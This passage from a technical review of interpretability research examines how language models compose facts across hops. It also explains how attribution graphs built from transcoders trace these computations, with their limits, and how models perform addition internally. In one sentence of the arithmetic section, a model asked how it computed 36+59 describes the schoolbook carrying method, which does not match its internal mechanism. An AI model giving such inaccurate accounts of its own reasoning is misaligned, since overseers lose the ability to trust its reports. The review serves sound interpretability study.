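| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. These figures date from January 2026, so today's best models probably do better. Gemini's score is less certain than the others because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its written reasoning and had to suppress it with the prompt and reject any response that included it.

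Many of these questions have a year as an intermediate step, so the 5% result from 2024 was not a permanent limit. Newer models may be better at using years, or the easier questions may explain some of the difference.

Accuracy on longer questions depends on more than the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, which it could look up in parallel. Accuracy fell to 7.3% when the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum. Models know the elements well, so they seem to have trouble using a number they have just computed to look up another fact. Parallel clues are also unlikely to explain the correct answers to the element questions, because neither fact in the sum points to a particular element.

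Lack of depth doesn't fully explain these failures either. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It therefore had enough layers for four lookups in a row when attention could find the facts in the text. Looking up a fact in the model's weights may take more layers, or the fact may be available only in layers that have already run.

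Meaningless filler after the question, counting from 1 to 300, also raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler adds positions but no layers, so it might help by giving the model several attempts at the same lookup, some of which resolve the bridge entity early enough for the next step.

Smaller models can struggle even with two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models by asking for a birth year that they can find only through another person born in the same year. After training on a trillion tokens, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most models stayed near chance. With 500 tokens of background text, even the largest models lost most of their advantage.

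### Learning to combine facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data included every fact and some of the questions that combined them, and the test used new combinations. This let the researchers control exactly what the models could have memorised.

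With 500 people and 20 relations, the models learned two-hop questions almost perfectly from about 20,000 examples. Three hops needed ten times as many examples and four hops a hundred times as many, mainly because the number of possible relation sequences grows to 20⁴ = 160,000 at four hops. With the first two relations fixed, about 20,000 examples were enough for four hops. Teaching shorter questions first also helped, so that four hops needed only five times as many examples as two hops.

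Yao and colleagues patched activations in the four-hop model between questions that differed in only one entity along the chain, such as two questions with different first bridges but the same second bridge. In this case, replacing the activation at the last token with the one from the other question had a large effect in the first layer and little effect higher up, as expected if the model had already replaced the first bridge with the second. For later bridges, the effect appeared in successively higher layers. This is unusually clear evidence that the model works one step at a time, though the model was trained on little besides such questions.

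Yao and colleagues also prove that longer chains can require more layers. For a model with L layers, d numbers per activation, H attention heads and p bits of precision per number, some sets of relations require

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

to answer every k-hop question, assuming that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question asks about. The required depth grows in proportion to k, but the constant is so small that this has no practical force here. With 768 numbers per activation, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, four hops require at least 0.000003 layers. The patching experiment is much better evidence that the model needs several layers.

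Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why a model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. Each fact appeared on its own in the training data, but 5% never appeared in a two-hop example. These are labelled "isolated" in the table below, and the rest are labelled "practised". The last column is for a looped version of the model, which runs four layers twice.

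| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeeded | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the successes by taking the model's representation of the bridge entity from one fact and inserting it into a question that reached the same entity through another fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, because the model represented the same entity differently in different contexts. As these representations became more alike, the answer survived the replacement more often and accuracy on new combinations rose. Both improvements occurred together, first for practised facts and later for isolated ones.

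A consistent representation of the bridge was still not enough when the second fact was isolated. On single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers only had to learn to output it. In a two-hop question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for isolated facts. Looping largely solved this by letting the lower layers process the bridge again. The experiment supports the main idea behind "hopping too late", but here the upper layers never learned the lookup, however early the bridge arrives.

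Looping may help less when the bridge entity has not served as a bridge in training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested questions whose bridge had appeared in no two-hop training example. Standard and looped transformers answered almost none of them. The experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues isolated only individual facts, so most entities had probably served as bridges in other examples.

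Zhang and Chen's own design passes the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of its three variants answered almost every question when training rewarded only the final answer. When training covered every token, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined. The model could still recall both facts, but it could no longer complete the second hop.

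Shi found a similar problem in ordinary pretrained models. After fine-tuning on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, the models could state it but answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that depended on it. Before the change, they had answered 51 to 54% of the corresponding questions. Shi compared h, the activation at a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, with e, the model's ordinary activation for the new country, using

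distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

In Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after, so the description had not come to represent the new country. Replacing only that activation with e raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20% in each of the three models tested. Adding the distance to the training objective also raised accuracy, to 62–71%.

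These results strongly suggest that the second hop uses the bridge's representation and that the representation has to be in the right form. They don't quite rule out parallel clues, because inserting "Japan" might just add a general Japanese signal to a question about heads of state.

### Answers that appear before their bridges

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve the entities in order. They used Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, they could first decode the final answer from the last token at layer 4.24 on average, and the first bridge from the subject at layer 5.61, a pattern they call layer-order inversion.

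In Llama 3, the bridge entity in two-hop questions appeared at layer 4.61 on average and the answer at layer 10.11, the same order Biran and colleagues found. In GPT-J, the final answer did not come before the first bridge on average, even with four hops. But individual questions varied. Among the Llama 3 questions where both entities were decodable, the answer came first in 37.2% with two hops, 46.0% with three and 69.8% with four.

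Some of these early answers may be coincidences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, including common countries and cities that happen to match an answer. If they followed Biran and colleagues' procedure, inserting each activation at all 32 layers and generating three texts each time, every activation had 96 chances to produce the expected name. Recording the earliest success makes the result especially sensitive to lucky matches. Liu and colleagues removed the texts least related to the question, and the inversion on four-hop questions remained. It would also help to know how often equally common but wrong answers appear just as early.

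Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract model. Early layers recall many facts that the context makes likely, possibly including the final answer, and attention in later layers selects the relevant ones. If x is the question, eₙ the answer and π a possible path to it, then

P(eₙ | x) = Σ P(π | x) P(eₙ | π, x)

where the sum runs over all the paths. One path is the chain, whose probability of success is the product of its steps. Another recalls the answer directly from the context.

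In an invented example, a model takes the chain 70% of the time and the direct path 30% of the time, and the direct path is right in 40% of the cases where it is used. If each step of the chain succeeds 90% of the time, the direct path supplies 17% of the correct answers on two-hop questions and 21% on four-hop questions. If each step succeeds only 70% of the time, the shares are 26% and 42%. The direct path's share is larger for longer questions and weaker models because the chain fails more often.

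### A chain or a sum over paths?

Liu and colleagues' equation can't be wrong, because it only adds up the possible paths to an answer. A strict chain is the special case in which one path has all the weight. The two accounts make different predictions only if we can estimate those weights, which the equation doesn't specify.

They found some evidence by replacing individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, changing early activations near the end of the prompt had a larger effect than changing those at the subject, especially on longer questions, which is consistent with a weaker model using a direct path. In Llama 3, changing those near the end had a much smaller effect than changing those at the subject. Yet Llama 3 is the model where the average order reversed, so many of its early answers may be decodable without contributing much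 to the output.

Other findings do require more than one path to the answer. Models sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly when they can't answer one of its parts, which can't be explained if they always work one step at a time. Filler tokens also help, which is easier to explain if the model makes several attempts than if it follows a single sequence through a fixed number of layers.

Back-patching fits both accounts. Biran and colleagues attribute its success to giving the second hop more layers, while Liu and colleagues suggest that it strengthens early recall of the answer. Shi's replacement is harder to explain by early recall, because the inserted activation came from a sentence that named only a country. It contained nothing specific to the question about the country's head of state, so the model still had to combine the country with the rest of the question.

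The best current explanation for how models answer two-hop questions seems to be a chain supplemented by direct associations. The chain probably contributes more when a model has learned to use the bridge in the right form, and less when the bridge is a country whose associations already point to the answer. There is less evidence for longer questions. A useful experiment would swap the first bridge at the subject in the four-hop questions where the answer appears early. If the early answer came from direct recall, it should still appear after the swap, and the final output would show whether the model followed the chain or the association.

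## How are whole chains drawn as attribution graphs, and how far can the graphs be trusted?

A swap can only test a step that the experimenter has already thought of, but an attribution graph can suggest new ones. The graph is a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. It can therefore also show a chain and a direct association supporting the same answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues used it to study the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

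The contributions in such a graph come from a replacement model, a more readable model that imitates parts of the original. A graph can therefore be wrong about the original model even if it describes the replacement model perfectly.

### Replacing neurons with features

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues replace them with the features of a transcoder, a network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that learns to reconstruct an activation from itself, describe what the activation contains. A transcoder's features also stand in for the MLP's computation.

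Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the imitated MLP output ŷ_l are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_1→l a_1 + D_2→l a_2 + … + D_l→l a_l

The matrix E_l measures how strongly each feature is present, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix D_k→l converts the features of layer k into their contribution at layer l. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce

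Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y_l is the real MLP output and the sum runs over all layers. The first term rewards accurate imitation. The second keeps most features inactive, which tends to make the active ones easier to interpret, and λ sets the balance between them.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, whose largest transcoder had 10 million features with about 88 active.

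The replacement model keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output. It is a rough copy, because an error in one layer disturbs the features in the next. For the 18-layer model, the copy chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the copy would probably match the original more often on ordinary text.

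### Matching the original on one prompt

To trace a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, specific to one prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the divisors in its rescaling steps. The local replacement model uses these recorded values instead of computing its own. At every layer and position, the researchers also add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation, which appears in the graph as an error node.

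Error nodes make the local replacement model give exactly the same output as the original model. They would do so even if the features were useless, so the matching output is not evidence that the features are good.

With attention and rescaling frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w_s→t

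where a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is a weight that covers every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention, without passing through another feature. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.7 to an Austin feature, and a Dallas feature has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 7 and 3, so the Austin feature receives 10 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

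A full graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

### Adding up the routes

A feature may matter mainly through other features, so single edges are a poor guide to its importance. To measure total influence, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let A be the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then contains the strength of every two-edge route, A³ that of every three-edge route, and so on. The total influence is

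B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

In an example graph with three nodes, Austin gets 0.7 of its input from Texas and 0.3 directly from Dallas, and Texas gets all its input from Dallas. The only two-edge route runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin and has a strength of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. No route has more than two edges, so B = A + A².

| Source and target | Direct (A) | Through Texas (A²) | Total (B) |
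|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas to Austin | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Dallas to Austin | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

All of Austin's input therefore begins with Dallas, and 70% of it passes through Texas. We can't safely call the answer 70% two-step reasoning, though, because the calculation drops the signs of the contributions. If the direct contribution from Dallas were −3 instead of 3, A and B would be the same, but Austin would receive 7 − 3 = 4, and only the route through Texas would support it.

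Error nodes reduce how much of the answer a graph explains. Suppose an error node supplies half of Texas's input and Dallas supplies the other half. Dallas's influence on Austin falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the error node accounts for the other 0.35. The replacement score is the share of influence that begins with the prompt's tokens, which is 0.65 here. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. With weights of 1 for Austin and 0.7 for Texas, it is (1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) / 1.7 = 0.79. Completeness is more lenient because it counts all of Austin's input as explained, even though part of it comes from Texas, which the graph only half explains.

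### From thousands of nodes to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically keeps one node in ten and one edge in 500. On a prompt that asked the 18-layer model to finish an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58, while a looser one left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

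Researchers then label the surviving features by reading texts in which each one is strongly active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features against every two-digit sum, and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5.

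The last step is to combine related features by hand into groups called supernodes, because individual features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. None of the automated grouping methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

Grouping features makes the graph readable, but it also gives the researcher a lot of freedom. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" is more strongly active on the word "synergy". They included it because it had a relevant role on that prompt, which is reasonable, but a researcher who expects a particular step could probably find features that seem to represent it.

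### The chain and the shortcut on the Dallas prompt

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Dallas features promote a group of Texas features. The Texas features promote a group labelled "say Austin", whose features make "Austin" more likely as the next word. Another route starts at the word "capital" and leads to a group labelled "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin".

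Some edges also run directly from Dallas features to Austin features, without passing through Texas. The Texas and "say a capital" groups support the output "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, but that it also uses a shortcut.

They tested this account in the original model by inhibiting each group, which means setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's answers were no longer capitals.

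For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found its California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places also produced the corresponding capitals, but some, all involving places that are not US states, needed stronger injections. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt. These swaps are somewhat weaker evidence because stronger injections risk producing unnatural activations.

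The experiments show that the Texas features determine which capital the model names, but they don't clearly rule out parallel clues. In the graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" are separate inputs that add up to "say Austin". A general Texan signal and a general capital signal would combine in the same way. Both accounts predict the results of the inhibition tests and the swap. The Texas group also doesn't purely represent the state, since one of its features is active on text about law and government in Texas.

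A more decisive experiment would activate only the Texas group in a prompt that doesn't ask for a capital and check whether "say Austin" stays inactive. If "say Austin" becomes active only when the prompt also asks for a capital, the model is doing more than adding two associations.

### Interventions that agree with the graph by construction

Changing a cross-layer feature is complicated because it contributes to many layers. If an experimenter added the change at every layer during an ordinary forward pass, some of the effect could be counted twice, since the MLP output in layer 3 may already reflect the change in layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate in advance what the MLP outputs would be with the feature changed, hold them at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. They keep the attention patterns fixed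 throughout.

So some of the graph's predictions can't fail. Suppose the experimenter inhibits a Dallas feature in layer 1 and holds the MLP outputs fixed up to layer 5, where a Texas feature reads the residual stream. The Texas feature's activation will fall by the amount the graph predicts, because the same weights determine both the edge and the experiment's result. In the Dallas case, the weakening of the Texas group may therefore be partly or wholly guaranteed. The effect on the "say Austin" features is informative if they lie above the chosen layer, and the change in the model's answer is even more informative.

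Ameisen and colleagues also have some freedom in how they intervene. They typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they use negative multiples. They also often inject new features at well above their usual strength. On one acronym prompt, inhibiting a group of features at −1 times its original activation barely changed the output, but the expected effect appeared at −5. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra strength makes up for the rest.

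On the other hand, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions. They regard changes in the original model's output as the most important evidence. This seems right, because "Sacramento" is a specific new answer that neither the transcoder nor constrained patching guarantees. But an output can't confirm every edge in the graph, because many different graphs with a Texas group would predict the same answer.

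### How closely does the copy match?

The published figures for the method come from two different models, and it is easy to attach them to the wrong one.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 18-layer model, 10 million features |
| Completeness on an example prompt | 0.80 | 18-layer model, 10 million features |
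| Replacement on the same prompt | 0.61 | 18-layer model, 10 million features |
| Correlation between predicted and observed effects of one feature on another | 0.72 | Model not specified |
| Prompts with satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The reconstruction error is the difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs, relative to the size of the real outputs. It was nearly twice as high for Haiku as for the 18-layer model, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features. The scores of 0.80 and 0.61 therefore probably overstate how well the method explains Haiku.

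The example prompt was "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer one, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. A high completeness score can be misleading because most nodes may have a largely explained input while few complete routes lead back to the prompt.

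Imitating the model better doesn't necessarily produce a better graph either. In a joint survey of the field, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations compared transcoder designs. Training one GPT-2 transcoder further to match the model's predictions reduced a standard measure of the difference between their probabilities from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

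The correlation of 0.72 comes from an experiment on 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in a graph, measured how much the later features changed, and compared the result with the influence that the graph predicted. It is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, so it shows that the graph ranks effects fairly well by size but doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right. Some of the agreement may also be guaranteed, because they used constrained patching over a short range of layers.

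A harder test is to make the same disturbance in the original model and the local replacement model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 18-layer model. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations more accurately, seemed to do slightly worse on this test.

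This is a serious limitation for tracing hidden chains, because each step takes the prediction further from the layer where it is most reliable. We can be more confident in a single edge between nearby layers than in a route through five groups of features. The successful swaps show that some long routes predict the output, but the researchers selected those cases.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as a biased sample that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They obtained insight they judged satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure doesn't measure the graphs' accuracy, since being able to read a graph doesn't show whether it is right.

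### What the graphs leave out

Attention patterns are probably the most important omission. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" mainly to a feature active on the text following "(B)". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct year. Through further interventions, they found three "correct answer" features that were crucial, probably because they directed attention to the right option.

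The same problem affects simpler prompts. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", an important effect of the "opposite" features on the "large" features seems to come from changing which tokens the model attends to, so it is missing from the graph. More recent tools are meant to fill this gap, including one from the research group OpenMOSS that also traces how attention patterns form. It is now available on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

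Cross-layer features also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a route of seven Copenhagen features that passed the same concept upwards. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and means a missing feature is less likely to break the route. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, and the cross-layer graph left this out. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the answer developed.

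For this reason, the number of edges between Dallas and Austin is weak evidence of how many operations the model performed. In an example from the 18-layer model, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 edges long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. To establish the order of events in the original network, researchers need to intervene at different depths, for example by comparing swaps of the intermediate and of the answer across layers.

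The graphs also leave out features that other features have switched off, because they include only active ones. In Haiku, features for known people and known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. A graph of a correct answer about Michael Jordan would omit these suppressed features, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had stayed active. Researchers can find such features by comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

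Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes for researchers to trace a behavior to its source. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell where the refusal had started.

Each graph describes only one prompt. The survey that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce compares a graph to an execution trace, which records what a program did on one input. A graph can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin without showing how it stores state capitals in general. The survey also notes that transcoders can break a smooth internal structure, such as a representation of numbers, into many separate features.

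### A test on a known mechanism

One way to check a graph's accuracy is to test it on a task whose mechanism researchers already understand. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found a group of MLP neurons that raise the scores of two-digit endings greater than the starting year's last two digits and lower the scores of smaller ones.

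In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model, GPT-2 small. The resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time. The researchers made a graph for the prompt about 1711 and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely endings. They then varied the starting year across about a hundred prompts to see which endings each feature promoted.

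Several of the most influential features did promote larger numbers, but they divided the task differently from the neurons. The top feature for the ending "18" favoured large endings, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison.

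Some other features were more surprising. One promoted even endings after odd starting years. It was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposites in general. Another, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

The graph showed relevant parts of the mechanism without anyone specifying in advance what to look for, and it took less work than the original study. But someone who had only the graph might have concluded that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases, whereas the original study found neurons with a fairly consistent greater-than pattern. Goodfire notes that selecting features from many prompts might give a cleaner result. The comparison also relied on the features' calculated contributions to the output, and for unclear reasons, some of these didn't match the texts in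 which the same features were most active.

Other groups have reproduced the general method on open models. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's survey, the resulting graphs are generally sensible but contain gaps and uninterpretable parts. Most of these models are small, so the replications are better evidence of whether the method works at all than of whether it can explain today's largest models.

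### Can a program do the grouping?

An experienced researcher may need about two hours to interpret one graph, and most work still depends on people doing this by hand. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces the manual grouping with fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts involved. A program records where each feature is most active in these prompts and uses the pattern to assign it a role and a name. For example, on the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to respond to "is". On the short prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "Say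 (capital)".

They tested the program on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the program placed 458 of them in eight groups. The human version had 21 features in five groups.

| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Completeness | Replacement | Swaps that produced "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |
| Human | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |
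| Random features | Not reported | Not reported | 0 of 49 |

In each swap, the experimenters started with a prompt about one of the other 49 states, suppressed that state's features and amplified the Dallas, Texas or Austin features. The program's completeness and replacement scores are higher partly because it included over twenty times as many features. The extra features brought almost no advantage in the swaps, which suggests that the 21 features chosen by a person included most of what mattered. However, the human version also relied on the program. People had grouped only the Dallas graph, so the program supplied the features to suppress in both cases.

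The controls are the best part of the experiment. Birardi and Paulo matched the random features to the program's choices in number and layer, and they let attention respond normally, so fewer of the effects could be guaranteed by the setup. They also tried choosing features by their influence in the graph, without using the labels, but this worked for at most 6 of the 49 states. On three of the four kinds of question they studied, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did but rarely produced the intended new answer, so measuring only suppression would have favoured the random features.

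Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the program's groups produced the new capital 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. On other subjects, the success rate ranged from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names. These are best-case figures, because the experimenters tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They gave the random features the same chances, so the labels clearly capture something real.

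Many of the combinations behind the 72.8% figure also amplified features for the new capital itself, so the figure is not a success rate for the chain from city to state to capital. When the experimenters changed only the state features, at a single fixed strength, they got the new capital for 24.1% of pairs, compared with 8.3% when they changed only the city features. Both rates may be too low, since most successful swaps in the strength search used a much weaker setting than the fixed one, and Gemma-2-2B often fails to name the less familiar capitals even without an intervention. State swaps also worked better than city swaps in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment on a larger Gemma model.

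Automatic grouping does not fix the mismatch between the replacement model and the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid this mismatch by tracing contributions between the model's own MLP neurons. They found that neurons describe activations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Ameisen and colleagues had found their transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons, so graphs built from neurons may be harder to read, but their nodes certainly exist in the original model.

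## When is the internal computation something other than a forward chain?

Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", a feature for sums that end in 5 and a feature for sums near 92 belong to separate paths, which meet only at the end. A researcher who expects a chain can usually find one, and may arrange these features into the method taught at school, which gives the final digit first, then a carried 1, then the tens.

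### Adding 36 and 59

In their attribution graph, one path handles the final digits exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. In the least precise path, a feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which contributes to a feature for sums near 92. The paths then feed into features for sums ending in 95.

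This method needs no carrying. The final digit leaves 85, 95 and 105 as candidates, and of these only 95 is close to 92. Schoolbook addition needs the carried 1 because it adds the tens digits alone, while the rough path adds the approximate sizes of the whole numbers. (Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method, as Lindsey and colleagues report.)

Each path does have an order of its own, and a short argument shows why it must. A feature adds up its inputs, so before the threshold its response to a + b is some function of a plus some function of b. Call this response f(a, b). Then

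f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total, f, is above zero. Then f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4), because both sides add the same four contributions. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs a layer of features for particular combinations, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, so the computation is several short chains side by side.

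To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6. This weakened the whole final-digit path but left the near-92 features mostly intact. The model answered 98, as though a second 9 had replaced the missing 6, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the features for a final 9 did not fit this pattern, because the model answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They warn against reading too much into such patterns. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path and left the final digit unchanged.

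The 98 is weak evidence for separate paths, because a model that carried the 1 could also produce it as the correct answer to 39 + 59. The intact near-92 features are better evidence, though holding MLP outputs fixed during the intervention may guarantee part of that result. A swap that removes the carry would be more decisive. If we changed the final digit of 59 from 9 to 0, schoolbook addition would give 36 + 50 = 86. A model with separate paths should instead answer 96, because the sum would stay near 92 while its last digit changed to 6.

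The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

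A sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but the multiplication sign also leads later features to use the 9 as an intermediate result. So the order that Gurnee and colleagues found between the operations of a longer calculation needn't hold within each operation.

### A bag of heuristics or a clock?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar view by studying neurons in four open models. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than applying a general procedure or memorising every sum. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules raise the scores of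 other sets of numbers, and 158 gets the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues first used patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. With everything else replaced by its average, these components kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A match required the prompts that most activated a neuron to overlap with those the heuristic covered by a threshold of 0.6, so some of the matches are probably loose.

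Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified mechanism. In three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the activation for a number a is well described by

h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

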